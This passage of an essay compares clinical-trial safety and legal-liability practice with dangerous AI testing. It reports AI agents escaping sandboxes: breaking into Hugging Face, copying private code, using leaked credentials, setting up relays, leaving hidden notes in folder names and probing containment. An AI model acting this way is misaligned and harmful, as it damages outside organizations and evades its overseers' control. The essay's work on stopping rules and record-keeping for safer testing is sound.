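The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence at every look. The statistician Stuart Pocock calculated that a p-value threshold of 0.0158 at each of five looks keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%. But this makes the final test much stricter than usual, so the trial needs more participants. The other two common methods save most of that 5% for the final look.

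The Haybittle-Peto boundary requires a p-value below 0.001 at each early look at the data and below the usual 0.05 at the final one. Four early looks add at most 0.4 percentage points (4 × 0.001) to the chance of a false alarm, so the total is at most 5.4%. A stricter version lowers the final threshold by the same amount, to 0.046, which keeps the total within 5%.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts extremely strict and relaxes steadily. With five looks, Z must exceed 4.56 / √k in either direction at look k, which is 4.56 at the first look, 3.23 at the second and 2.04 at the last. Since Z is S / √k, the running total S must pass the same threshold, 4.56 in either direction, at every look. Luck will almost never produce such a total in a single batch, but is much more likely to over five.

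| Look | No correction | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.05 | 0.0417 |
| Total chance of a false alarm | 14.2% | 5% | At most 5.4% | 5% |

The O'Brien-Fleming method requires few extra participants. In an example from the lecture notes with four looks at the data, a trial that would need 165 people in each group without early looks needs 168 with an O'Brien-Fleming-style boundary and 195 with a Pocock-style boundary.

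These corrections assume that the researchers report every look at the data. Suppose Halden wants to show that a new monitor catches more escape attempts than its old one. It compares the two after each batch of runs and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The published result looks like a single test with a 5% error rate, although the true rate may be 14% or more. Readers could detect this only from a plan that fixed the number of looks or a complete log of them. In 1974, Klim McPherson recommended that researchers state the number and timing of looks in the protocol, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

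### Stopping for success and stopping for harm

Strict early boundaries make sense when a trial might stop because the treatment works. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from stroke patients. The trial planned to study 690 people but stopped enrolling after results from 174 crossed a boundary set in advance. Continuing would have denied some patients a treatment already supported by the evidence. But a trial that stops early for success tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the results. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials that found a significant effect was 0.53.

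The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit, even though repeated checks can produce false alarms about harm too. A committee that wrongly stops a trial of a safe drug delays a useful treatment, but participants may die if it wrongly lets a trial of a dangerous drug continue.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how hard it can be for people who believe in a treatment to stop a trial. It gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. According to the University of Washington notes, some doctors were so sure the drugs saved lives that they thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. The investigators proposed a statistical test for benefit only, but the monitoring board insisted on a boundary for harm as well.

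In September 1988, the board saw that 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. That difference would have crossed the harm boundary, but the boundary was not yet in force. The members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and they decided that the trial should continue whichever group it was. By April 1989, the counts were 35 and 13, and the difference had crossed the boundary. The board then asked which group was which and learned that the group with 35 was taking the drugs. It checked for mislabeled pills and errors in assigning patients to groups, then stopped the two drugs that seemed responsible.

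The case is useful because everyone involved appears to have been honest. The board members found the result so hard to believe that they looked for other explanations, and a boundary they had fixed earlier gave them a reason to act. The lecture notes also conclude that the board should not have blinded itself. Not knowing which group is being harmed does not make a safety committee more objective, and it can delay a decision.

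However, a committee may stop a trial before the results reach a statistical boundary. Ciolino and colleagues describe an Alzheimer's drug trial that ended after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people because of serious signs of liver damage, without any formal boundary for benefit. Sometimes a single event is enough. The FDA's example is agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, where one case may be enough to judge whether the drug was the cause. An agent that reaches the internet from a closed sandbox is more like a case of agranulocytosis than a heart attack in an elderly patient, so a stopping rule for an AI test need not require a statistical pattern.

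### Three trials that went wrong

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999, he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died four days after receiving the treatment. FDA investigators found that his ammonia level had been above the protocol's limit when he received the dose. Earlier participants had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have told the agency at once and halted the trial. The consent form also did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving similar treatments.

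Gelsinger's case is the easiest of the three to judge from documents, because the protocol set limits, the medical records showed that the researchers had exceeded them, and the missing reports could be dated. It was enough to show that the researchers had broken their own safety rules, without showing that anyone wished to harm Gelsinger. In 2005, the university and a Washington children's hospital together paid just over $1 million to settle the federal government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

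In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that no human had taken before. All six suffered a violent immune reaction and organ failure, although they survived. The British medicines regulator found some lapses in record-keeping and procedure, but none that explained the injuries. The staff had prepared and given the drug correctly, and had largely followed a protocol that the regulator and an ethics committee had approved.

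The protocol itself was unsafe. The drug acted much more strongly on human immune cells than on those of monkeys, so even one five-hundredth of the amount monkeys had tolerated was too high a dose. Staff also gave it to the men about ten minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. An expert group led by Gordon Duff later recommended starting with the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, and waiting to see how one person responded before treating the next.

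A developer could likewise produce a perfect record of following its plan. That record would rebut a charge that staff ignored the rules, but it would do little to show that the rules were good. The central question would be whether a careful person would have approved the plan given what was known at the time. In the drug trial, waiting between dosing the first man and the second had almost no downside, so the failure to wait looks hard to defend even without hindsight.

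The third disaster happened in Rennes, France, in January 2016, during a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474. Volunteers took it every day at increasing doses. On the evening of January 10, one man in the group on the highest repeated dose went to the hospital. The next morning, staff at Biotrial, the company running the trial, gave the drug to the other five in his group. The man died a week later. The other five were also hospitalized, four of them with neurological symptoms.

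France's social affairs inspectorate found that Biotrial had not properly checked the man's condition before giving the other volunteers another dose. It had not told them about his illness, so they couldn't reconsider their consent, and it was slow to inform the regulator. Biotrial disputed the criticism. When the man was admitted, his doctors did not know that the drug had made him ill, and a volunteer can fall ill for many reasons, but staff could have delayed one morning's dose while they looked for the cause.

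The French case is the closest medical parallel to OpenAI's decisions on June 27 and July 7. In both cases, people had a warning whose meaning was unclear, and they continued before they understood it. The timeline is more informative here than the protocol, because investigators need to know when staff first heard that something was wrong, what they did to learn more, and who decided to continue. The French inspectors could answer much of this from the times of the hospital admission and the next dose. OpenAI's published report does not establish who decided to continue.

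### Did public registration change what researchers did?

Trial registration guards against selective reporting. A researcher who measures 20 outcomes and reports only the best one can make a useless drug look effective. If the researcher must name the main outcome before the trial, readers can tell whether the researcher later changed it.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration works. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

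The share of successful trials fell from 57% to 8%. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the later trials had reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers running the later trials had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of those trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%.

But the study cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Every trial switched at the same point, so there were no later unregistered trials to compare. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop.

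Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same years give mixed results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported favorable results, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). However, the unregistered group is small, and researchers who skip registration may be less careful in other ways. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found that registered and unregistered trials were equally likely to favor the drug.

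Researchers often fail to report the outcomes they registered. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each of the 67 reports with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

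The COMPare team accepted that researchers could have a good reason to change an outcome, and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change. Even under this rule, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. The team followed the same rule in its own article, which identifies two measures it added after starting.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58. The journals published 23, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, though each comparison had taken the team one to seven hours. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because the original plan may be wrong. That is a fair reason to change a plan, but it doesn't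 explain why a researcher should leave the change out of the article.

More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) used the dated registry versions of 54 trials and found that 48% had made a major change to a main outcome. Most trials with substantive changes recorded them after collecting the data for the main outcome, and about 90% disclosed them in neither the registry nor the article. Many of the changes may be innocent, since the most common kind made an outcome more specific. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of gastroenterology trials, 32 of 56 discrepancies favored a significant result, while many of the others gave the researchers no obvious advantage.

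Registration has made changes to trial plans much easier to detect, but it has not made researchers follow their plans or journals enforce them. A developer that files a test plan with an outside body should get some credit, because others can then check whether it followed the plan. It should get considerably more credit if someone has compared the plan with the test.

### Compliance is evidence, and rarely immunity

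A sponsor that follows good clinical practice can still lose a lawsuit. American courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may decide that a careful person would have done more. This is sensible, because if approval and compliance had been a complete defense, nobody could have been held liable for the TGN1412 trial's plan, which dosed six people before learning how the first reacted.

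The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) is an important American exception. The health secretary can issue a declaration about a public health emergency that names the drugs, vaccines or devices needed against it. People and companies involved in developing, testing, distributing or using these products are then immune from claims for losses the products cause. The only statutory exception to this immunity is willful misconduct, according to *PREP Act Questions and Answers* from ASPR, the federal office that handles health emergencies.

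Willful misconduct is very hard to prove. Under the Act, the person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The Act describes this as a stricter standard than any form of negligence or recklessness. A manufacturer's conduct can count as willful misconduct only if the government also brings an enforcement action over it, according to *Declaration Granting Immunity to Manufacturers and Distributors of COVID-19 Countermeasures Issued*, a summary by the law firm Frost Brown Todd.

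With protection like this, Halden would probably escape liability even in the version where the head of testing read the engineer's warning and started the test anyway. She was reckless, but her purpose was to measure a danger, which is hardly wrongful. The PREP Act therefore protects more conduct than the failed Illinois bill, which would have left developers liable for recklessness.

But in return for this immunity, the Act set up a federal fund to compensate for serious injuries and deaths from covered products. The immunity applies only to listed products, and only when the government has decided that an emergency justifies it. It also leaves injunctions and FDA enforcement available, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Immunity from liability under the US PREP Act for medical countermeasures* explains. Similar immunity for AI developers would be hard to justify without a fund for victims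 and a public official who had decided that the particular tests were worth the risk. Even then, immunity this broad would remove most of the reason to examine a developer's records.

### The people at risk in an AI test have not agreed to it

The largest difference from AI testing is that trial participants normally learn about the risks, agree to take them and can leave at any time. The hospital scheduling firm never heard of Halden's test and could not have withdrawn from it. Consent doesn't excuse carelessness, but it helps justify the risks that remain after researchers have taken every reasonable precaution. A developer has no such justification for the risks it imposes on outsiders, so it arguably needs stronger evidence of care.

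Medicine permits some research without consent. For example, researchers who study cardiac arrest may have to treat an unconscious patient before anyone can find a relative. FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors* explains that such patients can neither consent nor refuse, and therefore need special safeguards. Researchers must consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place. The federal rule, published in the eCFR, also requires them to publish their plans and the expected risks and benefits beforehand, publish the results afterward, and set up an independent monitoring committee.

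These safeguards would only partly carry over to AI testing. A developer could disclose what kinds of dangerous tests it runs and appoint an outside committee to monitor them. But it could not easily consult the community, because an escaped agent might attack a computer anywhere. The emergency rule also requires that the research offer its patients a prospect of direct benefit, and Halden's test offered the scheduling firm none.

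Clinical trials are also better than AI tests at detecting harm. Doctors examine participants regularly, so they are likely to notice an injury, and a control group helps them tell whether the drug caused it. Nobody at Halden was examining the scheduling firm's computers, and OpenAI missed the Hugging Face breach for about a week. A developer's record of no reported harm is therefore much weaker evidence than the same record from a trial.

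Finally, participants usually know whom to ask for compensation. European law requires countries to ensure that insurance or a similar arrangement is in place for people injured in trials. The scheduling firm would first have to discover that the agent in its system belonged to Halden, and then bring its own claim.

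## When does security research count as good faith?

Security research, like medicine, relies on consent. Companies invite people to break into their systems to find flaws that can be fixed before criminals discover them. Without the owner's permission, the same break-in may be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking. Courts, prosecutors and companies have since developed fairly detailed rules for telling research from crime. But these rules are designed for researchers who choose which computer to enter, and a developer whose agent escapes has not chosen the computer it enters.

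### The experiment that escaped in 1988

In the fall of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, set out to show how weak computer network security was. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's opinion in his appeal, he meant it to use so little computing time that it wouldn't disrupt anyone's work. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally moved on if the computer reported that it did. But other programmers could have blocked the worm by making their computers report a copy falsely, so Morris had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

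Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the problem. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

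The Act then punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the loss. The court disagreed because an earlier version of the law had repeated the mental requirement before the part about damage, and Congress had dropped the repetition in 1986. "Intentionally" therefore applied only to the access, and Morris's efforts to keep the worm harmless were no defense. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

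The ruling leaves some room for honest accidents. The court quoted a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. This did not help Morris, because he had designed the worm to guess passwords and enter computers where he had no account.

A developer's instructions to an agent are the nearest equivalent to Morris's code. Halden told its agent to attack a mock server, and those instructions would be good evidence that Halden never meant to enter the hospital scheduling firm's system. In the version where the head of testing sends the agent against the live system, her instructions would show that she intended the access. Under *Morris*, having hoped to cause no damage would not help her.

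### What federal prosecutors agree not to charge

In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the evidence must show that the conduct met the department's definition of such research and that the person intended it to. The policy therefore uses the broader meaning of good faith, which requires more than honesty.

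Under the definition, researchers must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that this could exclude people who report a flaw but also get paid or speak about it at a conference. A developer's motives are usually mixed too, since a hacking test helps it both design safeguards and decide when to sell the model. A bigger obstacle is that the purpose must concern the computer the researcher entered. Halden had no purpose regarding the scheduling firm's computers, because it didn't know the agent was there.

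The research must also be "designed to avoid any harm" to individuals or the public. This is the most useful condition for judging an AI test because it concerns the plan, so a careful test that harms someone could still satisfy it. Halden would have a good argument if an outside red team had attacked the link for a month, but almost none if Halden had left the agent unattended over a four-day holiday.

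Finally, researchers must use what they learn primarily to improve the security or safety of that class of device or service, or of its users. A dated report to the maker of the flawed software is good evidence of this, so OpenAI's report to JFrog counts in its favor.

The department gives extortion as an example of bad faith. Calling the work research does not protect someone who looks for flaws in order to demand money from the owner. An AI developer would normally have no trouble avoiding extortion, so doing so is very weak evidence of good faith.

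Even a researcher who meets every condition gets limited protection. As EFF points out, the policy does not bind courts, a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not protect against civil suits or charges under state hacking laws. A lawyer interviewed for README's *How far can ‘good-faith’ hacking go?* noted that nobody had litigated its definition of good faith when the policy appeared. The policy does require prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act, and to inform the Deputy Attorney General if the specialists advise against it. A researcher with good records therefore has some chance of avoiding charges.

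### The copyright exemption

The department took its definition from the U.S. Copyright Office. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but a researcher may have to break one to find a flaw. Every three years, the Office considers temporary exemptions, and one covers good-faith security research.

Before the 2024 round, researchers asked for a similar exemption for red-teaming generative AI, including for problems such as biased output that are not security flaws in the usual sense. The Office declined in October 2024. It accepted that the research was valuable but found that the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms of service and control over accounts rather than from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Office probably read the copyright law correctly, but its decision left outside researchers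 dependent on the companies' permission.

The exemption matters much less to a developer testing its own model, because the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to bypass its own access controls.

### What written permission proves

Professional testers normally get written permission. The agreement defines the scope (which systems they may attack), the rules of engagement (such as permitted methods, hours and emergency contacts), and when they may disclose what they find. After an accident, anyone can compare these terms with the logs.

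A letter of authorization may not protect testers from arrest. In September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire broke into the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's judicial branch had hired Coalfire to test security, and the men showed sheriff's deputies a letter of authorization. The sheriff had them arrested anyway because, in his view, the state could not authorize a break-in at a county building. State court officials also said they had not expected a forced entry. Prosecutors charged the men with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020.

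The letter was strong evidence that the men were honest, but it could not show whether the client had the authority to let them in. The same limit applies to AI testing. OpenAI could authorize its agents to attack its own network, including its own copy of the package service, but it could not authorize them to attack Hugging Face.

Written terms can also show when a tester should have stopped. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy limits outside researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. They must not copy or delete data, and must coordinate with the company before publishing. A developer could reasonably set the same limits for its own agents, and a court could ask why it hadn't. OpenAI's agents went far beyond proving a flaw when they copied Hugging Face's private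 code.

### Safe harbors for people who test AI

Outside researchers who test AI models often have no agreement with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. Researchers responded by avoiding some subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts.

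Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or nonprofits decide who qualified. The proposal started from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research and extended it to research on any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. It covered only outsiders testing released models, not a company's own tests before release.

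In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that invite researchers to report flaws, introduced a similar safe harbor for AI research. Its chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Companies that adopt the new terms authorize good-faith testing for problems such as unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards. They promise not to sue over it and to support the researcher if someone else does.

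Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company also should not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established practice in the field, and the company cannot withdraw the safe harbor afterward. Without these rules, a company could decide that research was in bad faith because the findings were embarrassing. The safe harbor doesn't widen the scope of a program, so a researcher still has to check which systems the program includes.

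None of this helps a developer whose agent enters a stranger's system, because a company can give up only its own right to sue. Even if the scheduling firm had adopted HackerOne's terms for its own systems, Halden would probably not qualify, because it didn't enter those systems to look for flaws the firm could fix. AI developers can use the methods of authorized testing, such as a written scope and a duty to stop once a flaw is proven, but they have no good claim to the legal protection that comes with permission.

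### Does the hacking law reach a developer whose agent escapes?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why the government was not charging OpenAI under the Act, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a plausible case against a developer in OpenAI's position. The current Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". The lawyers argue that giving hacking tasks to a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could be reckless. They cite *Morris* and a 2021 ruling that let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. They also advise companies to record each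 decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and what containment they relied on, because this record can be an effective defense to a charge of recklessness.

In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the developer Laurie Voss replies that every relevant offense requires intentional access, even those that cover reckless or accidental damage. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to enter Hugging Face or knew that they had.

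Voss, who is not a lawyer, seems to have the better argument. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. Both cases suggest that people who enter a computer on purpose can be liable for damage they did not want, but neither shows that carelessness about an agent's escape can replace the intent to enter.

Prosecutors could try to rely on the agent's own purpose. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* says the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face. But a Ninth Circuit ruling on August 4, 2026, made this argument harder. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's site for its users. At the hearing, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", Stockopedia reported. The court held that the agent was "a tool, not a person" under the Act and that the user was the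 one who accessed Amazon's computers, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

The ruling does not necessarily protect a developer that tests its own agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and that the court left open a different result for more autonomous agents. The court was also deciding only whether Amazon should have a temporary order. In an internal test, the developer is itself the user, which makes it easier to argue that the developer accessed a third party's computer, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

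Evidence of what staff knew might help prove intent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to the doctrine of willful blindness, under which people cannot escape liability by refusing to check, much as in *Farmer*. The firm thinks intent is hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis. A log of warnings and how staff responded to them could therefore matter even under a law that requires intent.

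OpenAI had such warnings before it restarted its tests on July 7, but most of the known ones concerned agents reaching the internet, not breaking into a stranger's computer. Earlier incidents involving outsiders would be stronger evidence. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's complaint lists several, including at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. If whoever approved the restart knew of break-ins like these, the company could hardly call another one unexpected. Even so, willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but it probably would not satisfy a clause that requires intentional access.

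OpenAI staff also helped write the May 2026 paper that introduced ExploitGym. According to Voss, one model in that study captured 210 of the test's hidden targets, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw from the one assigned. The study also found that OpenAI's normal filters blocked every attempted exploit. So the company knew that models did not always use the assigned flaw, and it had filters that would stop them. But using the wrong flaw within a test is very different from attacking someone outside it, and the filters would have defeated the purpose of the evaluation. The company's knowledge is therefore better evidence of negligence than of criminal intent.

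Anthropic would probably be even harder to prosecute over its own incidents that summer. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic's models entered three organizations' systems because a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. If Anthropic's staff believed that too, this looks very much like the careless access that Congress meant to exclude.

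Above the Law finds most elements of the offense in OpenAI's own announcement but doubts that the company was criminally reckless. It compares switching off a model's safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which is not a crime. The comparison is fair only if the sandbox contained the model the way a closed track contains the car, so the evidence about the sandbox matters more than the decision to remove the safeguards.

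In a somewhat similar case, prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on a public road, although investigators found that the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. An AI test may have no equivalent of the safety driver, which is one more reason to record who approved the test and who monitored it.

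A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The access must already be illegal, so the order may make an investigation more likely but does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Civil claims and the British gap

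California's hacking law may be easier to apply to an AI developer than the federal Act, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone else's access. In September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under this law over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

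The nonprofit also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But state law still requires the nonprofit to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so willful blindness may be more useful here than in a federal prosecution.

Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that negligence may fit the incident better than the federal Act because negligence requires no intent. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say that breaches will be easier to call foreseeable if they become more common. In that case, a developer that tests in 2027 will need better evidence of care than one that tested in early 2026.

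British criminal law has a similar gap to the American Act. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorized access, which seems to be missing when an agent escapes. Section 3 covers recklessly impairing a computer's operation, but only if the person knew the act was unauthorized. The firm asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offense. If Parliament made it one, a developer's sandbox checks and stopping rules could determine whether it had committed a crime, whereas today they matter mainly to whether it must pay compensation.

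## What should be written down before and during a dangerous AI test?

A court would depend heavily on what staff wrote at the time to find out whether Halden checked its sandbox or had any rule for stopping the test. Five records cover most of what the court would need. Staff can write four before the test begins and fill in the fifth, the deviation record, as the test runs.

| Record | Question it answers | What it contains |
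|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Was the test worth the danger to outsiders? | Who could be hurt, how likely that is, and which safer test staff rejected and why |
| Test plan | What did the developer intend to do? | Model version, safeguards removed, containment assumptions, monitoring and named approvers |
| Red-team record | Had anyone tried to break the containment? | Attacks on the sandbox, failures found, and fixes retested |
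| Stopping rule | What would end the test? | Trigger, authority to halt, and conditions for restarting |
| Deviation record | Where did the test depart from the plan? | Date, change, reason and approver |

Official guidance on such records is very recent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the federal standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The practices are voluntary, but a court could still use them as a benchmark for reasonable care. They would be a fairer benchmark for a test in 2027 than for OpenAI's tests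 in July 2026, since the agencies published them only in October. On October 12, AISI also published its view of the practices developers most urgently need, and it plans to develop them with industry.

### Who could be hurt, and was there a safer test?

A risk assessment should name the outsiders an escaped agent would probably reach. Developers can partly predict who they are, because an agent with a task to finish tends to look wherever the answer might be. In May 2026, some of OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face in search of missing files. On May 26, agents found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, used them to create a repository there, and set up a relay for reaching other websites. This activity came from unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July breach. Still, anyone who had read those logs before July 7 and considered who an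 escape might harm could have put Hugging Face near the top of the list. OpenAI's report does not establish whether anyone had done so.

The estimate of likelihood should be specific enough that later events could contradict it. If Halden's assessment calls the risk of escape "low", nobody can show that it was wrong, but staff can check an estimate of "fewer than one escape in 2,000 runs".

Developers' published frameworks are weak on this point. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected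 in a young industry, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. But a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

A safer test that staff rejected is probably the easiest entry to leave out, but it may be the most useful to a court, because a negligence claim often depends on whether the defendant should have taken a further precaution. OpenAI let some agents reason for much longer than its public products allow, to measure their full ability. It later found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. A shorter limit would have been safer, but it might also have hidden what the model could do. That is a respectable reason to reject the shorter limit, and it is much more convincing if staff recorded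 it before the test rather than afterward.

Other precautions have almost no effect on the measurement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it. A developer that skipped this check would need a good explanation, although it can be difficult to tell whether a very hard task is impossible or just hasn't been solved yet.

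### What the test plan takes for granted

The plan should identify the exact version of the model and how staff trained it. The research agents that revived the message board in July had trained while the first one was running. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, the agents began leaving notes in folder names. Rebuilding a service doesn't change what a model has already learned, and a plan that included the model's training history would have given its approvers a chance to notice this.

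The record should also list each missing safeguard separately, because "safeguards off" can mean several things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into three organizations. The models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Removing a filter that blocks hacking helps to measure hacking, but it's hard to see what removing the monitoring would add. A developer who had to write a reason for each missing safeguard would probably notice this.

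Containment assumptions are the facts that must be true for the test to be safe. In Anthropic's case, the main one was that the models had no internet access. It was false because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, had misunderstood each other without knowing it. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't discover the problem until July 23, when it began reviewing old tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. A plan is much more useful if it records who checked each assumption and when. An entry such as "No internet access (Irregular to confirm)", with no name or date after it, might have exposed the misunderstanding before the first run.

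Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every partner that tests its unreleased models with weaker safeguards against hacking to verify the configuration before each evaluation. It says it follows the same practices. By default, these tests should have no outside connection except to the model. The instructions should state what is off limits as a command ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a description that may turn out to be false.

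However, the Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The American agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox. A plan written after that advice would be poor evidence of care if it assumed an agent wouldn't look for a way out.

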